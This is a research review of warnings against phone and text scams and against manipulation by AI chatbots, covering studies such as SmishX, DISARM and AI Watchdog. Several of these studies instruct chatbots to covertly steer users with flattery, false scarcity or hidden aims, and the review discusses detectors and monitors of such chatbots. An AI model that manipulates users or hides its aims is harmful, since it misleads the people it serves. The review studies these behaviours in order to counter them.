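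However, blocking doesn't always help. In the review by Chiantera and colleagues, warnings that interrupted people improved their behaviour in some studies and made it worse in others. This seems to contradict the browser figures of 79% and 13%. Blocking may help mainly by making people notice a warning, in which case an extra click would only annoy someone who has already seen the warning and decided it's wrong.

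Designers can also make warnings harder to click through without thinking. Vance and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which a warning's buttons changed position each time, and people ignored the warning less often in risky situations. This may help against habit, but not when a scammer on the phone is telling the victim which button to press.

### What the warning says

Longer warnings don't seem to work better than short ones. Pham and colleagues cite a long-running phishing experiment with more than 14,000 participants in which detailed warnings were not significantly more effective than brief ones. Several of their own interviewees said they would skip a long message, which may explain the result. But some less technical interviewees said the short version gave them only a vague sense of risk.

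Specific warnings have a better record than generic ones. Chiantera and colleagues distinguish generic warnings from those that name a type of threat and those that refer to the user's situation, such as a particular link. Of the five studies that used only the last kind, three found statistically reliable improvements, one reported mostly qualitative ones, and one had variable results. However, none of the studies varied only how specific the warning was, so other features may explain the difference.

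Language models make specific explanations easy to produce. In *Can You Walk Me Through It?*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built SmishX, a system that investigates a text message before judging it. SmishX first prompts a language model to pick out any link and brand name. It then follows the link to its final address, looks up that address's registration date, examines the website, and searches for the brand's real site. GPT-4o uses this evidence to write a short paragraph with a verdict, reasons and advice. The system judged 98.8% of 1,200 real messages correctly.

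In the first of two user studies, 125 people judged ten messages, half of them phishing, before and after reading SmishX's explanation.

| Type of message | Judged correctly before the explanation | Judged correctly afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 83.0% | 97.1% |
| Legitimate | 59.4% | 88.5% |
| All messages | 71.2% | 92.8% |

People over 65 improved as much as the rest. The gain was largest on legitimate messages, where a detector that only warns about scams can't help. But the explanation began with the verdict, and no group received only "likely phishing" or "likely legitimate", so the study can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of being told the answer.

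Of the 125 participants, 97 never pressed the button that led to a detailed report of the evidence, although 68% wanted to keep it. In fourteen comments, participants said that even the short version was too long.

Participants still disagreed with the AI in 90 of 1,250 judgements, and the AI was right every time. In 72 of these, people continued to distrust a legitimate message, often because it contained a shortened link. In the other 18, they still believed a phishing message. Some of these messages fitted what the person thought was happening, such as the delivery of a parcel they were expecting.

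A second study tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Wang and colleagues gave 50 new people the same ten messages plus a phishing message designed to fool the system, which called it legitimate. Before reading the system's explanation, 24 people correctly identified that message as phishing. After reading it, 18 of the 24 changed their minds and judged the message legitimate. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths, but even half would be worrying.

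A missed scam is more dangerous when the assistant vouches for messages than when it only warns. If a system that only warns misses a scam, the user still has their own suspicion, whereas SmishX gave people fluent reasons to drop theirs. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but people may also check them less.

### One alert or several during a scam call

The most direct test of warnings during a call comes from South Korea, where scammers often pose as prosecutors. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) played a simulated call to 90 adults aged 20 to 59. The caller said he was an investigator, that criminals had used accounts in the listener's name, and that the interview would be recorded. He then asked for bank details and said a summons would follow.

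One group received no alerts. A second saw a single alert when the caller asked for bank details. Throughout the call, the third saw alerts with a language model's predictions of what the caller would say next. These alerts also included a sound, the words "This is a scam call" and the logo of the national police. After each stage, listeners rated the caller from 1 (certainly an investigator) to 7 (certainly a scammer), with 4 meaning "not sure".

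| Stage of the call | No alert | One alert, at the fourth stage | Alerts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces a case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Links the listener to a crime | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Asks for bank details | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

In Kim and colleagues' study, people who had seen one alert scored about a point higher in the last two stages of the call than those who had seen none. Repeated alerts added only about 0.2 points more. Kim and colleagues concluded that a single alert was no better than none, because the two groups' average scores over the whole call (5.13 and 4.73) did not differ significantly. But those averages include three stages before the alert appeared, when it could not have had any effect.

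The three groups differed significantly in the last two stages, but most of the gap is between some warning and no warning, so the result doesn't establish that repeated alerts beat a single one. The group that got alerts throughout the call did score higher in earlier stages, but with 30 people per group those differences could easily be chance. If they are real, they would matter for scams in which the victim gives something away before the fourth stage.

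Suspicion fell in all three groups when the caller set up the recorded interview. Even listeners whose phones had been showing a warning that the call was a scam averaged 4.63, close to "not sure". An official-sounding procedure can apparently weaken a warning that is still on the screen.

The design also favours the repeated alerts because the researchers showed only predictions they considered accurate, so nobody saw the model guess wrong. A correct guess could be persuasive because the victim hears the caller say what the phone has just predicted, but a few wrong guesses might have the opposite effect. The experiment included no genuine calls, so it can't show whether the same alerts would make people distrust a real prosecutor.

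Kim and colleagues told listeners beforehand that the call might be a scam, as ethics required, so the group without alerts started at 5.07, already leaning towards "scammer". Participants in the SmishX study also knew that their job was to spot phishing. A real victim isn't looking for fraud, so a warning could be more useful because it raises a possibility they hadn't considered, or easier to dismiss because they already trust the caller. Studies with forewarned participants can't show which effect is larger.

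Evidence from real use is weaker still. Google reported that 49% of 400 survey respondents during the beta test of Scam Detection said the alert made them more cautious. The other 51% found it useful for other reasons, so the survey apparently either counted only people who liked the alert or asked everyone why they liked it. The survey recorded how people felt, but not how many of the calls were scams, how many people hung up, or whether anyone would otherwise have lost money.

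### Bank warnings and coached victims

A bank can warn people just as they are about to send money. British banks have a strong reason to do this well, because since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most customers whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. Under the regulator's guidance, a bank can use a warning as grounds for refusing a refund only if it was about the particular payment, not a routine warning of the kind that appears on most payments.

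That rule reflects a regulator's judgement about generic warnings. Few trials of bank messages have been published, and although banks can test different wordings on their customers, they have little reason to share the results with competitors or scammers. The email studies also support specific messages, but they have the weakness already described.

To show a specific message, the bank has to know what the payment is for, so many banking apps ask. Scammers can coach victims to give a false answer. Suppose 100 people are about to send money to a fake investment firm, and the scammer has told 40 of them to choose "family or friends". Even a perfect warning about investment scams would reach only the other 60. Some banks therefore also ask whether anyone has told the customer how to answer, but a coached victim may lie about that too.

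Scammers can also prepare victims for a warning. If a caller has already said that the bank will show a fraud warning, the caller looks well informed when it appears. Scammers can also respond to a warning after it appears. Kim and colleagues give the example of a caller who answers a "fake prosecutor" alert with forged court documents and more legal threats. A warning that predicts the scammer's next request might be harder to explain away, but the Korean experiment didn't test this because the simulated caller never responded to the alerts.

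Some scam victims don't believe a warning even when it is given in person. In 2018 a British couple, the Philipps, sent £700,000 abroad because a man had convinced them that they were helping the authorities to protect their savings. Police officers warned the couple that they might be victims of fraud, but they trusted the man instead. Their dispute with Barclays reached the UK Supreme Court in 2023.

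A delay gives the victim time to talk to someone else. In 2025 Google began a trial with several British banks of a warning that appears when someone opens a banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller. The user has to wait 30 seconds before continuing and can end the call with one tap. Google says the warning has led thousands of people to end such calls, but this figure has no comparison group. Half a minute may be enough to interrupt panic about a supposedly hacked account, but is unlikely to change the mind of someone who has been in love with the scammer for months. Since October 2024, British law has also allowed banks to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days, which leaves time for a longer conversation.

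Some evidence suggests that another person can help. Google cites a 2019 survey of Americans and Canadians by the FINRA Foundation, an investor-education charity, in which 51% of the victims who had experienced an intervention, for example by a bank teller or cashier, avoided losing money. The survey relied on victims' memories, and those who were stopped may have been less convinced by the scammer to begin with.

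In Singapore, a law that took effect in July 2025 lets the police order banks to restrict the accounts of a person who the police believe is being scammed and who refuses to stop sending money. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it.

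## Can an AI warn people that they are being manipulated?

Warnings about manipulation can work well when the system giving them already has information about what the manipulator is doing. In an experiment from October 2026, such warnings removed most of a chatbot's influence on people's beliefs. A system that relies only on the conversation makes many mistakes, and people often disagree about which of its warnings are wrong.

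### What makes influence manipulative?

Researchers usually treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion appeals to reasons and evidence, while manipulation is the harmful kind that deliberately undermines honesty, openness and the person's ability to decide for themselves. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) separates manipulation from coercion, such as threats, because coercion is open and manipulation is covert.

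These definitions handle clear cases but leave room for disagreement about others. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found that ideas of manipulation differ in how much weight they give to incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and that no definition had general support.

Suppose a person who sleeps badly asks a chatbot for help, and it recommends a paid meditation app. The chatbot gives accurate reasons and applies no pressure, but it doesn't mention that its maker earns a commission. This isn't manipulation if the definition requires pressure tactics, but it is if a hidden aim is enough. If the definition requires harm, no one can tell until they know whether the app helps. So a warning about this conversation could be correct under one definition and a false alarm under another. Fraud rarely causes this problem, because a fact such as whether the bank really called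 usually settles the question.

People's judgements also depend on things outside the conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults each chatted with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot argued for a set position using facts and evidence, and had instructions to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal.

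Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group without a notice, 13.1 points in the group with the label, and 6.3 points in the group that saw the chatbot's instructions. The label probably made no difference because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. People who saw the instructions also rated the conversation 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than people who saw only the label, although the chatbot had the same instructions in every group. A detector that read only the conversation would have missed the information that changed people's responses.

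The notice may also have prevented some reasonable persuasion, since the chatbot argued from facts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how much the chatbot persuaded people, which doesn't show how much of that persuasion was justified.

### People disagree about the labels

Researchers need examples labelled by people to train or test a manipulation detector. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 short dialogues from movie scripts and asked three students to judge each one for manipulation. The students disagreed on 27% of the dialogues. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.60, which researchers usually call moderate.

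Agreement was lower in *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), where five students reached a kappa of 0.43 on dialogues from reality television. They found anger and shaming fairly easy to recognise, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. This makes sense, because innocent people also deny things, and a short dialogue may not reveal whether a denial is true.

In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had language models write conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user, varying the chatbot's instructions. Annotators found manipulation in 84% of conversations where the chatbot was told to use a specific manipulative tactic, 75% where it was told only to be persuasive, and 10% where it was told only to be helpful.

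The annotators agreed on whether a conversation was manipulative (0.61) about as well as the students who read movie dialogues did. They agreed much less on which tactic was used, with scores from 0.17 to 0.59. They found gaslighting in 56% of the merely persuasive conversations. The study defined gaslighting as making someone doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice. A doctor who corrects a patient's mistaken belief does something similar, so some of these labels may describe ordinary disagreement.

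Suppose a detector copied these annotators perfectly, and one chatbot in 100 had instructions to manipulate. Out of 10,000 conversations, the detector would flag 84 of the 100 with manipulative instructions and 990 of the 9,900 with helpful ones. Only 8% of these warnings would be correct if judged by the chatbot's instructions, but all of them would be correct if judged by the annotators' labels.

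Conversations between people are harder still, because a partner or friend has no written instructions to check. The movie dialogues averaged six or seven lines, but in a real relationship, whether a remark is manipulative may depend on years of history that a monitor hasn't seen.

### What detectors find

Real detectors don't match annotators' judgments perfectly. While building their collection, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to search movie dialogues for manipulation. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged 464, about a third, to be manipulative.

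They then ran three models on 899 dialogues that all three students had judged free of manipulation. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of them (35%), and two small Llama 2 models from Meta flagged nearly all. GPT-4 tended to mistake swearing and rudeness for manipulation. The dialogues had been selected for manipulative-sounding language, so everyday conversation should produce fewer false alarms. But the test left out every dialogue on which the students disagreed, which may have lowered the false alarm rate.

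Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, did better on the conversations that Contro and colleagues collected. It caught 96% of those that annotators judged manipulative, and 87% of its flags were correct. By the annotators' figures, about two-thirds of the conversations were manipulative, so the model must have flagged nearly 30% of the others. If only one conversation in 100 were manipulative, about 3% of its warnings would be correct. Contro and colleagues concluded that the detectors they tested were not ready for real use, because false alarms would probably far outnumber correct warnings. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but developers would still have to choose whose judgment of what is manipulative to follow.

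Flagged conversations are also not necessarily the ones that sway people. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In most groups the chatbot had a hidden aim, which was harmful for some people (such as making them depend on the chatbot) and well-meaning for others. Participants rated a related belief on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

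The researchers then applied several existing detection methods to the transcripts. The methods that gave a yes-or-no verdict on manipulation showed almost no correlation with how far beliefs had moved (between −0.02 and 0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A simple rating of how persuasive the chatbot was had a correlation of 0.14. Language models that predicted the change in belief from the transcript and the person's starting belief did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46.

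One likely reason for the weak link is that honest advice also changes beliefs, and some people don't change their minds whatever a chatbot tells them. A detector could therefore identify every tactic correctly and still be a poor guide to whether the user needed protecting. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which chatbots with a hidden aim influenced people's decisions almost as much without explicit psychological tactics as with them. A detector that searches for tactics could also miss a chatbot that influences people without them.

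They also treat whether something is manipulation and whether it is wrong as separate questions. For example, a chatbot might secretly use guilt to get someone to sleep more. Some users would want a warning about that, while others would call it a false alarm.

### DISARM: warnings from a system that knows

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, set aside the detection problem to test the warnings themselves. They instructed their chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to steer people towards a harmful aim without revealing it. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

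Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan, choosing at most one of 17 tactics, such as flattery or false scarcity, and at most one of five hidden aims. To stay unpredictable, it could not pursue the same aim in two consecutive replies, and it eased off when the person resisted. DISARM, the warning system, took its labels from this plan, so it did not have to detect manipulation from the text.

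#### What users saw

After the chatbot's third reply, a notice appeared in the middle of the screen, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and identifying the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed the kind of pressure. Users could click the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, and an explanation of how it might work on them and what hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary at any time to see the share of replies that had used a tactic.

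This design came from interviews with 12 people who tried an earlier version. They read the tags but rarely used a panel that stayed open beside the chat and listed every tactic. Some found the panel overwhelming, and some complained that the first notice appeared before they had finished reading the reply it was about. The final version therefore delays the notice, interrupts only once and leaves the details optional.

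#### What happened

In the main experiment, 488 American adults rated how true they thought eight statements were, on topics such as overwork and whether companies can be trusted with personal data. Each person then chose one of the topics they had rated lowest and exchanged seven to ten messages with a manipulative chatbot. The chatbot was the same for the 238 people with DISARM and the 250 without it.

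| Average result | No warnings | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the conversation (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 35.5 |
| Movement towards the chatbot's hidden aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Rise in confidence in the belief | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
| "The advice was biased" (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| "The chatbot had good intentions" (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Plans to act on the advice (1 to 7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

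DISARM cut the movement by 78%. The 12-point gap is large, and its margin of error runs from about 8 to 16 points. Because people discussed topics they had rated low, some of their ratings would probably have risen the second time whatever the chatbot did. That would affect both groups about equally, so it doesn't explain the gap.

People rarely challenged the chatbot's motives, even with the tags in front of them. Of the DISARM group's 1,927 messages, about 40% offered no resistance, 28% argued with the chatbot's claims, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives (one person asked, "are you trying to manipulate me"). People who offered less resistance moved further towards the hidden aim. This doesn't prove that arguing back protects anyone, since people who are hard to persuade may also argue more.

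#### What the result leaves open

A product on someone's phone can't read a chatbot's private plan. Smith and colleagues tried to build a detector that read only the text instead, but abandoned the attempt. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.35 and 0.49. A language model that classified the replies agreed with them hardly better than chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11.

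The low agreement between the researchers also raises the question of whether the tags accurately describe the replies. The tags recorded what the chatbot had planned, which may not be what a careful reader would find in the reply. None of the 12 people interviewed rejected a tag outright, and several found that the tags matched what they had already sensed, but people tend to accept plausible labels.

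The bigger gap is that every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. Suspicion was always justified, so a person who distrusted everything after the first notice would have done as well as one who studied each tag. No group saw the notice without the tags, so a single general warning might have produced most of the effect. The study also can't show how much harm false alarms do. To test that, researchers would need to include an honest chatbot, with and without mistaken tags, and measure how much good advice people rejected.

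The harm from false alarms could easily outweigh the benefit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chatbot conversations are manipulative, and a detector flags 45 of those and 190 of the 950 honest ones. If each warning prevents 12 points of belief change in both kinds of conversation, and the honest advice would have moved people towards well-founded beliefs, the warnings block about four times as much good influence as bad. The real figures could be very different, but the DISARM experiment provides no data on honest conversations.

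The study also lasted one session, and people had to send at least seven messages. In real life, the best response to a manipulative chatbot may be to close it. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could lead people to think it is safe to keep chatting because the warnings are on.

### AI Watchdog: warnings from a real detector

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested warnings from a detector that had only the conversation. Their 150 American participants did two tasks with a chatbot. They planned a week in Paris, and they prepared a work presentation on the pros and cons of social media. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, gave 28 replies in all. Ten of them had instructions to include one of five manipulative patterns:

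- Empty flattery.
- Describing one product or brand much more warmly than another.
- Claiming human feelings or memories, such as remembering the smell of bread in Paris.
- Slipping in a topic that the user never raised.
- Encouraging the user to disregard health, safety or privacy.

The participant made a choice after each of these replies, so the researchers could count how often people went along with the chatbot. In one case, the chatbot called a hotel "a boutique gem" and described its rival in one plain sentence, though the praised hotel cost more and had a lower Google rating.

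A separate model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, checked every exchange, but only two of the five groups saw its warnings. When the model flagged a possible pattern, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the pattern and asked the user to think again about the exchange. One group could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing. Two other groups got a briefing about the five patterns before they started, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The last group got no help.

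| Group (30 people each) | Steered choices where people followed the chatbot | Manipulative replies that people reported |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

People who got warnings they could dismiss followed the chatbot in about five of ten steered choices, compared with seven of ten for those who got no help. When choosing a hotel, 13% of them took the worse deal, compared with 50% of those without help. Only this group's overall rate differed reliably from that of the group without help.

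The researchers had expected the written reply to make warnings more effective, but there was no sign that it did. The study doesn't show that the reply made them worse either, because with 30 people per group, the gap between the two kinds of warning could easily be chance. The briefings are also worth testing in a larger study, because they may have worked almost as well as the warnings and can't raise a false alarm about a particular conversation.

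#### Acting on warnings without noticing manipulation

Participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80% never did. Afterwards, they rated how present manipulation had been on a scale from 1 to 7. People who had seen dismissable warnings averaged 3.1, and people who had seen none averaged 3.5. That difference could be chance, but about a dozen warnings surprisingly did not raise the rating.

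Perhaps people didn't believe the dog, or didn't bother to report what it had already pointed out. Or perhaps the interruption made them pause before choosing, and people who pause decline more suggestions of every kind. If so, false alarms should also have made people turn down the harmless suggestions that the chatbot offered after ordinary replies, and the warnings' effect would not be limited to manipulation. But the study counts compliance only for the steered choices.

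It is also unclear how many of those choices mattered. In eight of the ten, the participant accepted or declined a suggestion. A suggestion that follows empty flattery may still be good, so declining it isn't always a success. The hotel choice is a better test, because people could compare prices and ratings. Some participants left the final choice in a task blank, and the researchers counted blanks as declining. That could exaggerate or hide part of a difference between groups if one group left more blanks than another.

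#### How many of the alerts were correct?

In the group with dismissable warnings, the detector caught an average of 8.73 of the ten scripted manipulations in each session and raised an average of 4.07 alerts on the other 18 replies. About 68% of the alerts people saw were therefore for scripted manipulations, compared with 70% in the group that had to reply.

However, GPT-4o didn't always follow the script. It wrote its replies live, so it sometimes left out a planned manipulation or added an unplanned one. Two of the researchers checked 150 randomly chosen replies without seeing the script. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 replies where the script called for it and in 2 of the other 99.

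If those rates held for the group with dismissable warnings, about nine of the ten scripted replies were actually manipulative, as was perhaps one ordinary reply in every three sessions. Nearly all the alerts on ordinary replies would then have been false alarms by the researchers' own standard. Between 59% and 71% of all alerts would have been correct, depending on how many fell on scripted replies that contained no manipulation.

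The detector's alerts would be much less reliable in real use, because more than a third of the chatbot's replies in the test were scripted to manipulate. The detector flagged about 23% of the ordinary replies. At that rate, someone who reads 20 ordinary replies a day would get more than four false alarms daily, compared with 36 a year from the scam detector in the earlier example. If one reply in 100 were manipulative, about 4% of the alerts would be correct.

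Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose this model because it matched the script 92% of the time in a trial, the best result of the nine models tested. During the experiment, it matched about 80% of the time. Newer models may do better.

#### Narrower questions get more agreement

The researchers who checked the replies in the AI Watchdog study agreed with each other much more often than annotators in the other studies.

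| Study | What people judged | Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Tactics and hidden aims in chatbot replies | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Whether a television dialogue was manipulative | 0.43 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a movie dialogue was manipulative | 0.60 |
| Contro and colleagues | Whether a simulated chatbot conversation was manipulative | 0.61 |
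| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Whether a chatbot reply contained one of five patterns | 0.78 |

The comparison is rough because the studies used different versions of the statistic and different material. The two people who judged the replies for AI Watchdog were the study's lead authors, who knew exactly what to look for.

But the patterns themselves probably helped. Several are close to matters of fact. A chatbot has never smelled bread in Paris, and anyone can look up which hotel has the better rating. A monitor could point out such facts without making any claim about manipulation. If it said "This hotel costs more and has a lower rating than the other one," users could check the warning and would know what to do next. Warnings like this would miss subtler cases, such as the hidden commission on the meditation app.

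### Who should run the monitor?

A chatbot's maker has the best access for detecting manipulation because it can read the chatbot's instructions and, in some systems, the reasoning the model writes before replying. DISARM had this kind of access.

The maker of an AI monitor also has a financial stake in what it flags. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes research by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, on products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika. The researchers studied how chatbots use people's emotions and desire for connection to keep them paying, sharing data and chatting. A monitor that flagged these practices would tend to reduce the maker's income.

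To protect itself, a company could define manipulation as guilt-tripping and threats, which its chatbot seldom uses, and leave out product recommendations that earn it money. It wouldn't have to falsify any warnings. Users couldn't tell, because a chat without a warning looks the same whether the chatbot is honest or the definition is narrow. Makers of prescribing software tend to warn too much, since they may be blamed for a missing alert. A chatbot's maker has a reason to warn too little, because every warning about its chatbot is evidence against the company.

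Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore kept AI Watchdog separate from the chatbot. Their prototype sent conversations to a server they ran, but they chose a model that anyone can download so that a later version could run on the user's own device. They consider local processing essential, and cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive.

Besides privacy, another reason is that a company monitoring conversations on a large scale might learn which users are easiest to steer. In the researchers' experiment, people who reported more trust in AI followed the chatbot's steering somewhat more often and noticed less manipulation. The links were modest, and the researchers measured trust after the tasks, so the conversation may have affected it.

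The maker of an independent monitor can have its own interests. AI Watchdog changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, and someone could misuse that power. For example, a chatbot company might build a monitor that flags a competitor's replies more readily than the company's own. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want independent auditors to check the monitor as well as the chatbot.

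An outside monitor also lacks the information that made DISARM accurate. One remedy is to make companies disclose their chatbots' aims. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, such a label had no measurable effect on persuasion, but showing people the chatbot's instructions halved it. They argue that disclosures of intent should be binding and open to audit, because companies could otherwise misrepresent their aims. A monitor could then use the declared aims when judging a reply, which would give it part of the access that DISARM had.

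Disclosure can't reveal an aim that nobody wrote down. A model may learn to flatter people because they rated flattering replies higher during its training, and its maker may not know. A single conversation may not expose steering either, since a chatbot choosing between two similar hotels could reasonably suggest either one. An auditor could ask the same question thousands of times and count the answers. If 80% of the replies recommend the hotel that pays a commission and 20% recommend a similar hotel that pays nothing, the pattern is evidence of steering even though no single reply looks manipulative.

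## Do warnings make people distrust what is genuine?

General advice about scams often makes people more suspicious of everything, including genuine messages. A correct verdict on a single message does less harm and can help people recognise genuine ones. Warnings can also lead people to trust a message wrongly because it carries no warning. Most of the evidence comes from training courses and news headlines, so it applies only partly to a phone that warns about calls.

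### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A person who catches more scams after a lesson or a warning may have become a better judge, or may just be calling more things scams. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two changes. In this theory, every message arouses some suspicion. Scams usually arouse more than genuine messages do, but some genuine messages seem more suspicious than some scams, so the reader has to choose a level of suspicion and reject any message above it.

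Discernment, which psychologists also call discrimination, is how far apart the two kinds of message are in the reader's mind. Response bias is where the reader draws the line, much as a detector has a threshold. The usual measure of discernment is

d′ = z(share of scams caught) − z(share of genuine messages rejected)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 31% becomes about −0.5, 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 84% becomes about 1. A reader with a d′ of 0 can't tell scams from genuine messages at all.

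Suppose two groups start out equally good at spotting scams and then take different courses.

| | Scams caught (of 100) | Genuine messages rejected (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups before | 69 | 31 | 1.0 |
| Group A afterwards | 84 | 31 | 1.5 |
| Group B afterwards | 84 | 50 | 1.0 |

Group A got better at telling scams from genuine messages. Group B only became more likely to call any message a scam, and its overall accuracy fell from 69% to 67%. Counting only the scams caught would make the two courses look equally good.

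The difference matters more in an ordinary inbox, where scams are rare. If 5 of 100 messages are scams, group B's course leads people to reject about 18 more genuine messages and catch less than one more scam. That may still be worthwhile if rejecting a message means ringing the bank to check, but it isn't if it means deleting a message about a hospital appointment.

### What scam lessons do to trust in real messages

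In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) asked 214 people, about half students and half aged 54 to 81, to judge 24 emails, of which 12 were scams. One group then read a list of warning signs, such as urgency, misspellings and requests for sensitive information. A second group read the list and also had to find the signs in three scam emails, and a third group got no training. Everyone then judged 24 new emails.

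| Group | Scams recognised | Genuine emails recognised | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70% → 67% | 65% → 63% | −0.09 → −0.08 |
| Reading only | 74% → 80% | 60% → 54% | −0.19 → −0.40 |
| Reading and practice | 70% → 81% | 59% → 46% | −0.16 → −0.52 |

In the last column, 0 means no bias either way, and a lower number means a stronger tendency to call emails scams. Both kinds of training strengthened this tendency, but neither improved d′. After the practice, people recognised fewer than half of the genuine emails, yet their average confidence in their answers rose from 7.25 to 7.68 out of 10.

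Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, found the same pattern among 1,000 people in Kenya, using real text messages. Half of the participants saw a short set of common tips, such as watching for typing errors, unknown senders and shortened links. Without tips, people recognised 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages in the second half of the test. Tips raised the figure for scams by 8 points and lowered the figure for genuine messages by 9. By the formula above, d′ is about 1.05 with or without tips. Paying people for correct answers made no real difference.

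Kubilay and colleagues then looked at which genuine messages people had rejected. Two of the four contained a feature that the tips warned about. The tips made people reject those two more often but had no clear effect on the other two. Four messages are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that banks and phone companies cause part of the problem by sending messages that look like scams.

Training people to spot scams doesn't always make them distrust genuine messages. Robb and Wendel (2021), in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, gave Americans an exercise lasting about four and a half minutes, with six practice messages, three fake and three genuinely from the Social Security Administration, the US pensions agency. After each guess, people learned the answer and saw which details gave it away. They became better at detecting fraud without trusting real messages less.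 The training also helped with fake Amazon messages. It worked for email but not for letters or texts, and the effect wore off with time.

A later study by Marguerite DeLiema, with Robb and Wendel, also found that interactive training did not make people overly cautious, according to *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams* from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College.

The practice messages may explain why these results differ. Participants in Alberts and colleagues' study practised only on scams, so they had no practice accepting genuine messages. But the studies also differed in their participants and test messages, and neither compared the same course with and without genuine examples. Robb and Wendel's finding about trust also rests on only five genuine test messages.

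The extra suspicion caused by scam training may not last. *ShieldUp!* (Roy, G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a phone game about scams on 3,000 people in India. Players got better at identifying scams than people who watched awareness videos or played an unrelated game. Right after the game or the videos, people also became more sceptical of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards. Three weeks later this scepticism had gone, while players were still better at spotting scams. The study seems to have followed up only the game and video groups, so the later result has no untrained group for comparison.

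If suspicion fades within weeks of a single lesson, a phone that warns its user every ten days might keep renewing it. None of these experiments tested whether repeated reminders do this.

People can also apply a warning sign too broadly and reject genuine messages. In *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, a study of training by voice assistant, one participant rejected a genuine email because it came from a mayor's office, reasoning that scammers use authority. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of scams by text message, describes a "security expertise bias", in which people with more security awareness are too suspicious and misjudge harmless messages.

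Investment education gives a more encouraging result. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* that short online lessons made American adults less susceptible to fraud, with effects that lasted at least three months after a reminder. They found no evidence that the lessons made people less willing to invest in general. However, someone who is willing to invest can still reject a particular honest offer, so this is a weaker test than asking people to sort real messages from fake ones.

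### The argument over inoculation

Much of the research on this question concerns fake news. Psychological inoculation, also called prebunking, is modeled on vaccination. It shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explains how the technique works, in the hope that they will resist the real thing. The best-known versions are online games that teach players the tricks behind misleading news.

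*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of two such games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. When the true and false news items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players rated all news as less true, like group B. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this distrust can do more harm than believing a falsehood, since someone who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may not get vaccinated.

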